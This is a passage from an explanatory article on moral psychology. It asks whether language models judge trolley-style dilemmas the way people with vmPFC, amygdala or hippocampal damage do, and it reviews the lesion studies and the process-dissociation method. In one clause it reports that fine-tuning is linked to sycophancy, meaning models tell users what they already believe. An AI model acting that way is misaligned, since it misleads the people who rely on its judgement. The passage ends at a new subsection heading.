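# Do language models judge moral dilemmas like people with impaired emotion?

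## Sacrificial dilemmas and why models are compared with patients

In a sacrificial dilemma, a person must decide whether to harm one person to save several. Psychologists have used these dilemmas for more than two decades, largely to study how emotion affects moral judgement, and some of the most informative evidence comes from people with impaired emotion. Patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex (vmPFC), a brain region above the eye sockets that is needed for normal social emotion, accept the harm more often than other people. Some studies report the same for people with psychopathy, a set of traits that includes callousness, shallow emotion and antisocial behaviour.

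Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can answer the same dilemmas. Because they have no body or bodily feeling, one might reasonably expect them to answer as these patients do. That expectation depends on a particular theory of why healthy people refuse to do the harm and on an assumption about where a model's answers come from, and either could be wrong.

### The switch and the footbridge

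The philosopher Philippa Foot proposed the original trolley case in 1967 to discuss the doctrine of double effect, which holds that a harm can be permissible if it is only foreseen, even when the same harm would be impermissible as a means. Judith Thomson later varied the case. *Early ethics* (2026), a study of preschool children, recounts this history. In *An fMRI Investigation of Emotional Engagement in Moral Judgment*, Greene, Sommerville and colleagues (2001) compared the two versions that matter most for psychology.

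In the switch case, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and you can hit a switch that turns it onto another track, where it will kill one person. In the footbridge case, you are standing on a bridge over the track beside a large stranger, and the only way to save the five is to push him off, so that his body stops the trolley and he dies. Most people approve of hitting the switch but not of pushing the stranger, although each act kills one person to save five.

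Kant's objection to using people as a means does not fully explain why most people approve of turning the trolley but not of pushing the man. Pushing the man uses him to stop the trolley, while the person on the side track just happens to be in the way. But in a third case, the side track loops back towards the five, and only the one person's body keeps the trolley from reaching them. Turning the trolley now uses that person too, and most people still approve. Greene and colleagues concluded that no consistent and readily accessible set of principles captures these intuitions. They asked instead how nearly everyone manages to make a distinction that is so hard to justify.

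For *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020) collected answers from 70,000 visitors to a website. Averaged over countries, 81 per cent would sacrifice the one person in the switch case, 72 per cent in the loop case and 51 per cent in the footbridge case. The order was the same in every country, but respondents in China and Japan accepted sacrifice far less often than those in the United States. The sample consisted of volunteers, about a third of them young, college-educated men. Still, about half of this large sample would push the man, so calling a model "more willing than people" means little without specifying which people.

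Greene's group generalised the two famous cases into two kinds of dilemma, personal and impersonal. They classed a dilemma as personal if the act could reasonably be expected to cause serious bodily harm to a particular person or to members of a particular group, and if that harm did not come from deflecting an existing threat onto someone else. All other dilemmas were impersonal. They said that someone who turns a trolley has "edited" a harm and someone who pushes a man has "authored" one. The personal set included taking one person's organs to give to five others and throwing people off a sinking lifeboat.

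Koenigs, Young and colleagues (2007) adapted these scenarios for *Damage to the prefrontal cortex increases utilitarian moral judgements*. Ten independent raters found the personal acts much more emotional than the impersonal ones, at 5.9 against 3.0 on a seven-point scale, so the division does track emotion. But it is a rough division, and Greene's group themselves called it a "first cut". Their impersonal set of 2001 included keeping the money from a lost wallet, which does not involve sacrificing anyone to save others.

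Researchers name the answers after two schools of moral philosophy. Utilitarians hold that the right act is the one that does the most good overall, while deontologists hold that duties and rights can forbid even that act. *Individual and Environmental Correlates of Adolescents' Moral Decision-Making in Moral Dilemmas* follows the usual practice and classes a "yes" as a utilitarian judgement and a "no" as a deontological one. But giving either answer does not mean that a person holds the matching philosophy. One person may agree to push the man out of concern for the five, and another because his death does not much trouble them. People may refuse out of horror, respect for a rule or reluctance to act at all. They may also be thinking of their reputation, since people who endorse sacrifice strike others as less trustworthy, according to research that Awad and colleagues cite. A utilitarian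 response is therefore just a yes to a harm that would save more people, and a deontological response is a no, whatever the reason.

### An alarm and a calculation

In Greene's dual-process account, the thought of pushing someone off the footbridge to his death triggers an automatic emotional response, while the thought of hitting a switch mostly does not. When the response is weak, people decide by slower reasoning about harms and benefits, which favours saving the five. A strong response usually leads them to reject the sacrifice, and anyone who still approves of it has to override that response.

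The 2001 study tested it in two experiments, each with nine undergraduates, who judged 60 dilemmas while lying in a brain scanner. Some of the dilemmas were not moral, such as whether to take a bus or a train. Personal dilemmas produced more activity than the other kinds in the medial frontal gyrus, the posterior cingulate gyrus and the angular gyrus, which earlier studies had tied to emotion. Personal dilemmas also produced less activity in areas tied to working memory.

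Response times provided a second test. In the Stroop task, people are slow to name the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour, because they read the word automatically and this interferes with naming the ink. If the alarm is also automatic, people who approve of a personal harm should be slow to say so. They were slow, and only on personal dilemmas. To check whether these answers were slow simply because they were unpopular, the second experiment included personal dilemmas where approval was the popular answer, such as whether to smother a crying baby whose noise would bring enemy soldiers to kill the whole group. Most participants approved, and they still took longer than people take to give the easy "no" in the footbridge dilemma.

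Evidence for the calculating half of the account came three years later, in *The neural bases of cognitive conflict and control in moral judgment* (Greene, Nystrom and colleagues, 2004). The study found that difficult personal dilemmas, in which serving the greater good requires a personal violation, engaged the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex and the anterior cingulate cortex, regions that support abstract reasoning and cognitive control. It concluded that "cognitive" and emotional processes both play crucial roles and sometimes compete. Greene's group described this conclusion as "descriptive rather than prescriptive", so it does not establish which answer to a dilemma is right.

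Koenigs and colleagues pointed out that activity in an emotional region might produce a judgement or follow from it, and brain images alone cannot show which. Neuroscientists also now assign most of the "emotional" areas in the 2001 images to the default mode network, which helps people picture scenes that are not in front of them. And a magnetic artefact kept the 2001 scanner from imaging the orbitofrontal cortex, which overlaps the vmPFC. To learn whether the emotional alarm changes people's judgements, researchers needed to study people in whom it is weak.

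### The vmPFC and the body

The vmPFC lies in the lower middle part of the prefrontal cortex and has no clear anatomical borders, according to *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex Damage* (McCormick, Ciaramelli and colleagues, 2018). In the most famous case of damage to it, an iron rod pierced Phineas Gage's prefrontal cortex in 1848. Gage could still speak, move and remember, but his friends said he was "no longer Gage", and his doctor, John Harlow, found him fitful, irreverent and impatient with advice.

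Neurons in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex (vmPFC) register the emotional value of what a person perceives, and the region's fibres run to parts of the basal forebrain and brainstem that produce the bodily responses of emotion. Researchers can measure some of these responses through skin conductance, which rises with slight sweating. In the Iowa Gambling Task, players draw cards from several decks, some of which pay well at first but lose money in the long run. Healthy players begin to show a skin response before they reach for a bad deck, and they learn to avoid it. Patients with vmPFC damage respond to wins and losses when they happen, but they never develop the anticipatory response and keep drawing from the bad decks. According to the somatic marker hypothesis, which *Decision-making and performance in the Iowa Gambling Task* (2025) reviews, bodily signals learned from past outcomes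 guide a choice before the person can explain it.

A similar signal could deter people from pushing the man in the footbridge dilemma. In *Is damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex associated with impaired empathy?*, Scheffer, Reber and colleagues (2026) summarise earlier findings that vmPFC patients show weaker bodily arousal when they look at people in pain and when they are about to make a hypothetical choice that would harm someone. The damage generally spares general intelligence, logical reasoning and explicit knowledge of social and moral norms. This combination of intact reasoning and weak bodily response invites the comparison with a machine.

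The patients' emotional life has changed in particular ways, but they still have one, so describing them as cold calculators is too simple. They can be short-tempered when someone frustrates or provokes them. When Scheffer and colleagues let 13 of them choose, trial by trial, whether to engage with another person's feelings, they did so about as often as people without such damage. A language model, by contrast, has never had an emotional life, unless something inside it functions like one.

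### How a language model comes to give a moral answer

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in an enormous body of text, most of it written by people. In an example from *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026), a model given the words "Stealing medicine for a dying child is morally" may assign a higher probability to "justified" than to "wrong". At this stage, the model's moral verdict is a prediction of how human writing would continue.

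Chatbots then go through fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples. In one common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people judge the model's replies, and developers adjust the model to make the kinds of replies those people preferred more likely. Developers usually want the assistant to be helpful and harmless. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (2025) links this training to answers that fit human values better and to sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they already believe. So a chatbot's answer to the footbridge case has at least two sources, human writing and the preferences of the people who judged the replies.

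Researchers already apply theories of human judgement to language models. *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?* (2026) bases its tests of seven models on Greene's account and Jonathan Haidt's. Haidt, a psychologist, argues that quick intuitions drive moral judgement and that reasoning mostly justifies it afterwards. It is unclear whether these theories apply to models, because three rival predictions about them are all plausible.

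If people refuse to push because they feel alarm, a system without feeling should readily accept the harm and treat the footbridge case much like the switch case. This missing-feeling prediction is the basis for comparing models with patients. Its weak step is the assumption that a model without alarm will weigh harms and benefits instead. Patients may do that, because they keep the ability to reason about outcomes and the norms that favour saving lives, but a text predictor might do something else.

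The inheritance prediction is that models pick up human patterns of moral judgment from their training text. People who feel the emotional alarm wrote most of that text, which includes their refusals, their reasons and their expressions of horror. A model could therefore judge pushing a person differently from flipping a switch, as people do, without feeling anything. There is some support for this. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* (2025) cites evidence that models pick up human-like moral biases from text, and in *A moral Turing test* (2026) two older GPT-3.5 models reproduced the difference between personal and impersonal dilemmas.

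The safety-training prediction is that models should refuse harm more than people do, because fine-tuning discourages replies that look harmful, such as a recommendation to shove a man to his death. In *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) found that models had a stronger tendency than people to judge harm done by acting more harshly than equal harm allowed by not acting. They traced this omission bias to fine-tuning for chatbot use. The bias may not reflect harm aversion, the tendency to reject a harmful act independently of its consequences, because a model might just favour doing nothing.

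These predictions can hold for different models, or for different stages of the same one. Training on text could give a model the human gap, and fine-tuning could then lower its acceptance in every dilemma. A single answer to the footbridge case is therefore weak evidence for any one explanation, because a "no" could come from inheritance or safety training, and a "yes" could come from missing feeling or from inheritance from the many people who would push.

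### Three senses of "judging like" a patient

A model that accepted harm exactly as often as vmPFC patients do would match their overall rate, but it could still differ from them in which harms it accepted. Suppose two respondents each judge ten personal and ten impersonal dilemmas. One accepts the harm in six of each. The other accepts it in nine of the impersonal dilemmas and three of the personal ones. Both accept 60 per cent of the harms, but only the second draws the distinction between personal and impersonal harm that the theory is about.

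In a stricter sense, a model judges like the patients only if it shows the same pattern across kinds of dilemma. Koenigs and colleagues designed their study to test whether emotion that depends on the vmPFC shapes moral judgement or only follows it. If it shapes judgement, they reasoned, patients should accept more harm than other people on personal dilemmas and answer normally on impersonal ones. If it only follows judgement, patients should answer normally on both. The patients differed from other people only on personal dilemmas. A model that accepted more harm than people do on every kind of dilemma might match the patients' overall rate but not their pattern.

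In the strictest sense, a model judges like these patients only if its judgments have the same cause. For the patients, there is evidence of the cause besides their answers to the dilemmas. Scans show the lesion, their skin responds abnormally to disturbing pictures, and clinical interviews and relatives' reports document how little empathy, embarrassment or guilt they display. A model has no prefrontal cortex, so "same cause" cannot mean damage to the same organ. It could mean that models normally contain some component that functions like the emotional alarm in people, and that in this model the component is weak or missing.

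Such claims are testable in principle, because researchers can remove parts of a network and see what changes. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* examines 14 models whose parameters are public. In each, it studies the ten attention heads (small processing units within the network) that a search had identified as moral. A head that affects the answer may respond to moral content, to any judgment of conduct (including whether it is rude or imprudent), or merely to a cue word. The study needed special controls to tell these apart. Outsiders cannot run the same test on a commercial chatbot whose developer keeps the parameters private.

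## How patients with brain damage judge the dilemmas

### Six patients in Iowa

Much of the reason to expect a system without feeling to accept harm comes from six patients with vmPFC damage, whom Koenigs and colleagues tested in Iowa. In two, the damage came from surgery to remove a tumour above the eye sockets, and in four, from a burst aneurysm in a nearby artery. All were adults when it happened, and the damage affected both sides of the brain. Their IQs ranged from 84 to 143. A neuropsychologist who did not know the study's hypotheses rated five of them as severely impaired in empathy, embarrassment and guilt. The sixth had a milder impairment.

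The researchers compared these patients with 12 healthy people and 12 people whose brain damage spared the regions thought to matter for emotion. They included the second group to check whether brain damage in general changes how people answer. Everyone read the same 50 scenarios on a screen, of which 18 had no moral content, 11 were impersonal dilemmas and 21 were personal ones. Each scenario ended with a question of the form "Would you … in order to …?", and a yes always meant carrying out the act.

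The vmPFC patients differed from the others only on some of the personal dilemmas. Koenigs and colleagues had split the 21 personal scenarios by how the comparison groups answered. The groups agreed on eight, apart from a single dissenting answer, and these became the low-conflict dilemmas. One is whether to abandon your baby to avoid the burden of caring for it. People disagreed on the other 13, the high-conflict dilemmas, which include the crying-baby case, and healthy participants took longer to answer them.

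The vmPFC patients refused all the low-conflict harms. They differed from the two comparison groups only on the 13 high-conflict dilemmas. On each of these, a larger share of vmPFC patients said yes than of either comparison group.

Koenigs and colleagues report the difference as an odds ratio of 4.70 against the healthy group and 5.38 against the patients with other brain damage. Odds are the number of yes answers for each no. McCormick, Rosenthal and colleagues (2016) report in *Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making* that the six patients accepted 70.5 per cent of the high-conflict harms on average, or about 2.4 yes answers for each no. Dividing those odds by 4.70 gives about one yes for every two noes, so the healthy group must have accepted roughly a third.

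The effect is large, but the sample is very small, and the difference from healthy people only just reached the usual threshold of significance (P = 0.05 after correction). The patients also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 29 percentage points, so at least one of the six must have accepted fewer than half of the harms.

The patients accepted none of the low-conflict harms, which independent raters had found just as emotional as the high-conflict ones. If the patients had simply lost their horror of hurting people, and nothing else held them back, one would expect them to accept at least a few. Koenigs and colleagues suggest that the patients fall back on explicit norms, which they still know: do not harm others, and do what is best for people overall. Abandoning a baby for convenience breaks both norms, while smothering one to save a group breaks the first but follows the second.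 This explains the pattern well enough if the second norm usually outweighs the first once the feeling is gone, though it is less clear why it should.

### Quicker answers and a missing skin response

An Italian group published a similar result in the same year. *Selective deficit in personal moral judgment following damage to ventromedial prefrontal cortex* (Ciaramelli, Muccioli and colleagues, 2007) compared seven vmPFC patients with 12 healthy people. The patients were more willing to accept personal violations and accepted them more quickly, but they answered impersonal and non-moral dilemmas much as the healthy group did. The faster answers fit Greene's account, in which accepting a personal violation takes longer when a person has to override an emotional response.

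Neither study measured the patients' bodily responses while they were deciding. Moretto, Làdavas and colleagues (2010), in *A psychophysiological investigation of moral judgment after ventromedial prefrontal damage*, recorded skin conductance while patients and healthy people considered the dilemmas. Healthy people produced a skin response before they endorsed a personal violation, and the vmPFC patients did not. Healthy participants with stronger anticipatory responses also gave fewer utilitarian answers. This is the most direct evidence that bodily alarm deters people from endorsing personal violations. But the link between stronger responses and fewer utilitarian answers is a correlation, and skin conductance measures how aroused people are, not what they feel.

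*Reduced empathic concern leads to utilitarian moral judgments in trait alexithymia* lists ten studies in which patients with frontal damage or dementia gave more utilitarian answers on high-conflict personal dilemmas. One is "Harming kin to save strangers", a 2011 study by Thomas, Croft and Tranel.

The ten studies are not all independent. Daniel Tranel co-wrote the Thomas, Koenigs and Taber-Thomas studies, and Elisabetta Làdavas and Giuseppe di Pellegrino co-wrote both Italian ones. People with damage confined to this region are rare, and the Iowa group recruits from a patient registry, so some people may have taken part in more than one study.

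### Judging failed attempts to harm

Someone who pushes the stranger off the footbridge both intends harm and causes it, so the dilemmas cannot show whether vmPFC patients are less troubled by the intention or by the result. Young, Bechara and colleagues (2010) separated the two in *Damage to Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex Impairs Judgment of Harmful Intent*, using short stories set in ordinary life. Suppose a woman stirs sugar into a friend's coffee, believing it is poison. She intends harm but causes none. If she stirs in poison, believing it is sugar, she causes harm without intending it.

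Nine vmPFC patients, seven people with other brain damage and eight healthy people rated such acts from 1 (morally forbidden) to 7 (morally permissible). The vmPFC patients rated accidents, successful attempts and harmless acts much as the others did, but were unusually lenient towards failed attempts. All nine rated a failed attempt to harm as more permissible than an accident. The comparison groups tended to rate the accident as more permissible, but the difference was not statistically reliable. The vmPFC patients had followed the stories, since they still rated a failed attempt as worse than a harmless act.

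Young and colleagues explain this by arguing that vmPFC patients respond emotionally to events that happen to them, such as losing money, but much less to events they have to infer or imagine. The patients have to infer another person's intention, so they feel little about it and judge a failed poisoning by its outcome, which is that nobody is hurt.

The same habit would favour approving the push in the footbridge dilemma, where pushing results in four fewer deaths. This explanation is an inference, because Young's team did not record emotional responses during the task. The evidence on accidents is also mixed. In a 2018 review, McCormick and colleagues reported that vmPFC patients judge accidental harm abnormally too.

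The poisoning stories have an advantage over trolley dilemmas as a test for other respondents, because nobody in them has to choose whom to sacrifice. A respondent could match the patients' acceptance rate on the high-conflict dilemmas and still condemn the failed poisoner as severely as healthy people do. That respondent would share only part of the patients' pattern.

### Dementia and head injury

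The behavioural variant of frontotemporal dementia gradually destroys tissue in the frontal and temporal lobes. Patients often become emotionally shallow and lose empathy, and they are also more willing to sacrifice one person to save others in personal dilemmas. Because the disease affects more than one region, it is hard to tell which loss is responsible for these judgments.

*Moral processing deficit in behavioral variant frontotemporal dementia* reports that patients with less grey matter in the vmPFC gave more utilitarian answers. The disease had mostly damaged the front of their temporal lobes, but the amount of damage there did not predict how many utilitarian answers they gave. The paper also describes Chiong and colleagues' finding that, in patients with this dementia who gave more utilitarian answers, personal dilemmas engaged the default mode network less than usual. They also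 found that a second network, which helps to pick out what is emotionally important, had less influence over the default mode network in these patients.

A study of head injuries found a similar pattern. Martins, Faísca and colleagues (2012), in *Atypical moral judgment following traumatic brain injury*, gave 22 dilemmas to 29 people with traumatic brain injuries and 41 healthy people. The injured group gave more utilitarian answers to personal dilemmas and had difficulty recognising social emotions. Both conditions usually harm several abilities, so these studies are stronger evidence that the pattern exists than that loss of emotion causes it.

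### Damage in childhood

People who suffer vmPFC damage as adults have already relied on the region for decades. To find out what happens when the damage comes earlier, Bradley Taber-Thomas, Erik Asp and colleagues recruited people who had suffered it at 16 or younger and gave them 50 scenarios of the same form. The University of Iowa's *UI study suggests that the ventromedial prefrontal cortex is critical* (2014) describes their research.

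This time the researchers divided the low-conflict scenarios into two kinds. In self-serving scenarios, the person would break a moral rule for their own benefit, for instance by harming an annoying boss. In utilitarian scenarios, the person would commit a minor wrong to help others, such as lying to save people from physical harm.

On the high-conflict dilemmas, the people injured early accepted more harm than the comparison groups, as adult patients do. But they also endorsed far more of the self-serving acts. One person, injured early in childhood, said it would be fine to lie on a CV or to harm the annoying boss. Those injured before the age of five endorsed the most such acts, followed by those injured at school age. People injured as adults rarely endorsed any, much like healthy people. On the utilitarian low-conflict scenarios, the early-injured group answered normally and approved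 of most of the acts, which suggests that other people's welfare still mattered to them but that they gave it too little weight against their own.

Taber-Thomas's group suggests that children need the vmPFC to learn that selfish acts are unpleasant. A child who grabs a toy sees the other child's distress, is scolded by a parent, and over time comes to dislike the thought of grabbing. Once a person has learned this, later damage to the vmPFC does not undo it. Tranel compared the answers of the people injured early in life with those of people with psychopathy, though the latter's brains look normal on an ordinary scan.

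The finding complicates the missing-feeling prediction. If a language model lacks feelings, it has always lacked them, so in that respect it is most like someone injured in infancy, who accepts selfish harms that people injured as adults refuse. But the human writing it was trained on contains an enormous number of explicit moral rules, and Koenigs and colleagues think people injured as adults rely on such rules. Lack of feeling alone therefore does not determine whether a model should be expected to approve of harming the annoying boss.

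### Damage that makes people refuse

If all emotional impairment led people to accept sacrifice, damage to the amygdala would too. The amygdala is a small structure deep in each temporal lobe that is central to emotional learning. In *Breakdown of utilitarian moral judgement after basolateral amygdala damage*, van Honk, Terburg and colleagues (2022) tested five people from Namaqualand, a poor and remote part of South Africa. All five had Urbach-Wiethe disease, a genetic disorder that in this population can calcify the basolateral part of the amygdala on both sides while leaving the rest intact. The comparison group was eleven healthy people from the same area, matched for age, IQ, income and religion. Both groups judged Koenigs's 50 scenarios in Afrikaans.

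The five patients almost never agreed to a sacrifice. On dilemmas that put a victim's life at risk, they said yes at a rate 61 percentage points lower than the healthy group, and every patient said yes less often than every healthy participant. The groups did not differ significantly on moral dilemmas in which nobody would die. In the standard trolley case, every healthy participant but no patient would hit the switch. When asked whether to sacrifice one person in a vaccine test that would save millions, all but one of the healthy participants said yes, while none of the patients did.

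The patients' judgments did not depend on whether the harm was personal or impersonal, or on whether their own life was among those at stake. But when the choice was only whether to encourage the use of a vaccine that would make a small number of people ill, more than half of the patients agreed to do so.

Afterwards, the researchers asked the participants to explain their answers to the trolley case. The patients understood that five people would die. Four of the five said they could not do it because it was too distressing and "hurts too much". The fifth could not explain the choice but said it felt like the best thing to do. Van Honk's team calls these refusals irrational, though many deontologists would dispute this. The team also advises some caution about the interviews, but nothing in them suggests that the patients lacked feeling.

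Van Honk and colleagues explain the result with a distinction from research on learning. A person can value an act by habit, based on past rewards and punishments for similar acts, without considering what it will cause this time. This is called "model-free" valuation. In "model-based" valuation, the person works out the likely outcome and values the act by that. In rats, model-based choices depend on the basolateral amygdala. If the same is true in people, the patients kept their learned aversion to killing but lost the ability to give the five lives enough weight. Choosing to save the five would then also require a brain region involved in emotion, so both answers to a dilemma would depend on feelings, either about the act or about its result.

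The patients' refusals do not mean that they care more about others in every situation. In an earlier game, the South African patients had entrusted strangers with twice as much money as healthy people did, without expecting a fair return, and van Honk's team speculated that they do not routinely put themselves ahead of others. Kalenscher, Lüpken and colleagues (2025), in *Steeper social discounting after human basolateral amygdala damage*, tested five people with the same disease and found that their generosity fell faster than usual as the recipient became more socially distant, which does not fit well with that speculation.

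The hippocampus, which lies behind the amygdala, is best known for its role in memory. McCormick, Rosenthal and colleagues replaced the American details in Koenigs's scenarios with British ones and gave them to five men with hippocampal damage and 11 healthy men. The patients had severe memory problems after brain inflammation, but their reasoning was intact and scans showed no loss in the amygdala or the vmPFC. They answered normally on the non-moral, impersonal and low-conflict scenarios. On the high-conflict ones, they accepted 33.8 per cent of the harms, compared with 65.0 per cent for the healthy men.

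One of these dilemmas is set in a damaged submarine. A crew member is dying of his wounds, and the others will have enough oxygen only if the captain shoots him. Healthy men said that they first felt how terrible it would be to kill someone, then pictured the scene and what would follow, and sometimes worked out a rule, for example that a fatally wounded soldier may be killed to save the rest. The patients mostly went by gut feeling and seldom pictured anything. Their skin responses were stronger than the healthy men's on every kind of scenario, including the non-moral ones. McCormick and colleagues concluded that the patients could not bring the future benefits to mind, so nothing offset their aversion to killing.

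Other studies of the hippocampus have had conflicting results. As van Honk and colleagues recount, in 2016 Craver and colleagues found no overall abnormality in patients whose damage included the hippocampus, although a minority accepted far more sacrifice than usual. In 2021 Verfaellie and colleagues found that patients with shrinkage of the hippocampus and one amygdala accepted less sacrifice, but a patient with shrinkage of the hippocampus and both amygdalae accepted more. The evidence from the basolateral amygdala is clearer, though it too comes from only five people.

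Acceptance rates among healthy people also varied between the two studies. The healthy British men accepted 65.0 per cent of the high-conflict harms, nearly as many as the American vmPFC patients did, while the British patients with hippocampal damage accepted about as many as healthy Americans. The studies differed in country and date, and the British participants were all men, whereas half of the vmPFC patients were women. Whatever the reason for the variation, a new respondent's acceptance rate of 65 or 70 per cent is a sign of brain damage only if it differs from the rate among comparable people who answered the same questions.

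Different kinds of emotional impairment change moral judgment in different ways. People with adult vmPFC damage accept more harm in high-conflict dilemmas, and those with childhood vmPFC damage also accept more selfish harm. People with basolateral amygdala damage refuse nearly all sacrifice. A respondent with no emotion at all would presumably lack both the aversion to harm that vmPFC patients have lost and the feeling for outcomes that van Honk's amygdala patients seem to have lost. We can't predict from these studies how it would answer.

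### What the vmPFC patients have lost

According to the dual-process account, vmPFC damage removes the emotional reaction to harming someone and leaves only reasoning about outcomes. The patients' missing skin response and quick answers both support this account.

The evidence that fits that reading least well comes from the Ultimatum Game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. After a rejection, neither gets anything, so someone who cares only about the payoff should accept even a very unfair share. vmPFC patients reject unfair offers more often than other people, whereas they should reject them less often if the damage had made them care only about the payoff.

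Moll and de Oliveira-Souza (2007) responded to Koenigs's study in *Moral judgments, emotions and the utilitarian brain* and pressed the Ultimatum Game objection in a second comment, *Response to Greene* (2007). In their view, the patients have lost prosocial feelings such as guilt and compassion, which depend on the vmPFC and the neighbouring frontal pole, but they have not lost emotion in general, and reasoning has not become dominant. Anger and indignation depend on a different part of the prefrontal cortex, which the damage spares, so the patients still readily punish a stingy player even though they feel little compassion for the man on the footbridge. Moll and de Oliveira-Souza also doubted that the dorsolateral areas in Greene's scans perform specifically moral calculations, since those areas support working memory and control in tasks of all kinds.

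Koenigs and colleagues had anticipated the problem in their original paper. They attributed the rejections to the short temper these patients show when frustrated. An insulting offer of real money frustrates the patient, whereas a hypothetical trolley threatens only strangers. Relatives' reports fit this explanation. McCormick, Rosenthal and colleagues compared ratings of personality change and found that vmPFC patients had become markedly more irritable and hippocampal patients hardly at all.

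This answer leaves room for only a modest version of Greene's account, in which the emotional reaction against personal harm is one emotion among several and the patients have lost that one. The account can no longer describe a general contest between emotion and reason in which the patients represent reason. *The role of social cognition in decision making* similarly concludes that a simple explanation in terms of altered emotional responsiveness does not look viable. It adds that players in economic games win or lose real money, while nobody knows what the patients would do on a real footbridge.

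Moll and de Oliveira-Souza's view does not explain why patients would still choose to save the five people on the track, since a person who has lost compassion should feel less for them as well as for the man on the bridge. The patients may be following an explicit norm, as Koenigs and colleagues suppose, or they may retain some concern for others, as people injured as children apparently do. Yes-or-no answers cannot distinguish these explanations. Process dissociation and the CNI model are attempts to measure harm aversion and concern for outcomes separately.

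Others dispute what the vmPFC does. Greene himself moved beyond describing it as a simple alarm and proposed, with Amitai Shenhav, that it integrates different considerations into an overall moral judgement. Hu and Jiang (2014), in *An emotion regulation role of ventromedial prefrontal cortex in moral judgment*, argue that it regulates emotion. Damage would then leave feelings poorly controlled, which fits patients' angry rejections in the Ultimatum Game but not their lack of a skin response before a personal harm.

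Damage to the vmPFC can also impair abilities other than emotion. Schneider and Koenigs (2017) reviewed studies of vmPFC patients and found deficits in thinking about the future, imagining alternatives, recognising emotions and remembering accurately, as well as in arousal and empathy. Any of these might affect a moral judgement. McCormick, Rosenthal and colleagues suspect that vmPFC patients have trouble picturing the scene, like the hippocampal patients they studied. Hippocampal patients would still feel the aversion and so refuse, while vmPFC patients would not feel it and so accept.

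The behavioural pattern is better supported than any of these explanations. Two research groups found that vmPFC damage selectively raises acceptance of personal harm, and the dementia studies suggest the same region is involved. Loss of social emotion is probably part of the cause, given Moretto's skin measurements. The stronger claim, that people without emotion become utilitarian, does not fit the findings from the Ultimatum Game or the South African patients.

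### A checklist of the vmPFC profile

The profile below describes people injured as adults. "Normal" means similar to comparable respondents who answered the same questions in the same wording. The third and fourth items matter most, but only in combination, because a respondent who accepts more high-conflict harm but also accepts low-conflict harm is more like the people injured in childhood, or may just tend to answer yes.

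1. Non-moral choices are normal. A respondent who fails here may have misunderstood the task.
2. Answers to impersonal dilemmas are normal. Koenigs's impersonal set, like Greene's, includes cases in which nobody is sacrificed, so a fair test should also look at the sacrificial cases separately.
3. Acceptance of high-conflict personal harm is raised, with odds about five times the normal odds. The increase appears across the whole set of dilemmas and does not come from a few odd scenarios.
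4. Refusal of low-conflict personal harm is complete, even though the acts are just as emotional. This includes harm for one's own benefit.
5. Acceptance of personal harm comes faster than normal. Computing time is not an obvious equivalent of a person's hesitation, so this item is hard to apply to a language model.
6. No anticipatory skin response precedes the acceptance of a personal harm. A language model has no skin, and its lack of a response therefore counts for nothing either way.
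7. Failed attempts to harm seem unusually permissible, more so than accidents. In Young's study, judgements of successful attempts, accidents and harmless acts were normal.
8. Rejection of unfair offers in the Ultimatum Game is more frequent than normal. A respondent that calmly takes whatever it can get does not match the patients.
9. General intelligence and explicit knowledge of moral norms are largely intact, while relatives and clinicians report little empathy, embarrassment or guilt in daily life.

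## Separating weak aversion to harm from strong concern for outcomes

The vmPFC patients accepted more high-conflict harms than other people did, but we cannot tell why from their yes answers alone. Either a stronger wish to save many people or a weaker reluctance to harm one person would produce more yes answers, because each dilemma offers only two options and accepting one means rejecting the other.

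*Reasoning Supports Utilitarian Resolutions to Moral Dilemmas Across Diverse Measures* (Patil, Zucchelli and colleagues, 2020) connects this flaw with a long dispute in moral psychology. Several studies had found that callous people more often choose to sacrifice one person to save others, and some critics concluded that the dilemmas measure dark traits rather than concern for the greater good. But those studies gave each person a single score, which can't distinguish indifference to the victim from concern for the many.

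### Process dissociation

Conway and Gawronski (2013) used paired dilemmas in *Deontological and utilitarian inclinations in moral decision making* to separate weak aversion to harm from strong concern for outcomes. In one pair, which Patil and colleagues describe, the incongruent version asks whether scientists may sacrifice animals in experiments that could lead to a life-saving drug. The congruent version asks the same about a cosmetic that keeps skin smooth. Harm aversion leads people to reject both experiments, while concern for outcomes leads them to accept the first and reject the second. Someone who accepts the drug experiments is responding to what the harm achieves if they reject the cosmetic ones, but not if they accept both.

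The method describes each respondent with two probabilities. U is the probability that concern for outcomes decides the answer. D is the probability that harm aversion decides it when concern for outcomes has not. If neither decides, the model assumes that the respondent accepts the harm. On congruent dilemmas, either concern leads to a refusal:

P(reject, congruent) = U + (1 − U)D

On incongruent dilemmas, concern for outcomes leads to acceptance, so only harm aversion can produce a refusal:

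P(reject, incongruent) = (1 − U)D

U is therefore the first probability minus the second, and D is P(reject, incongruent) divided by (1 − U).

Suppose two people, Ana and Ben, each accept 7 of 10 incongruent harms. Both refuse 0.30 of them, so a simple count would score them the same. But Ana accepts only 1 of 10 congruent harms, so her U is 0.90 − 0.30 = 0.60 and her D is 0.30 / 0.40 = 0.75. Ben accepts 6 of the 10, so his U is 0.40 − 0.30 = 0.10 and his D is 0.30 / 0.90 = 0.33. On these figures, Ana cares a good deal about outcomes and strongly dislikes doing harm, while Ben cares little about outcomes and has only a weak aversion to harm.

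There is decent evidence that U and D measure different things. Conway and Gawronski found that giving people a second mental task at the same time lowered U without changing D, and that an intervention meant to increase empathy raised D without changing U. Patil and colleagues gave paired dilemmas to 2,125 people and measured their reasoning with questionnaires, puzzles and learning games that reward planning ahead. Better reasoners had a higher U on average, but their D did not reliably differ. In an earlier study of 1,236 people, the same team scored conventional dilemmas on a single scale, and the link with reasoning was inconclusive.

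Patil and colleagues warn, however, that U and D are response tendencies, and each can have several causes. A high D may come from empathy with the victim or dislike of the act itself, and a high U from careful reasoning or a wish to be a moral person. A low D therefore does not prove that a feeling is missing, let alone show which one.

### Which concern comes first

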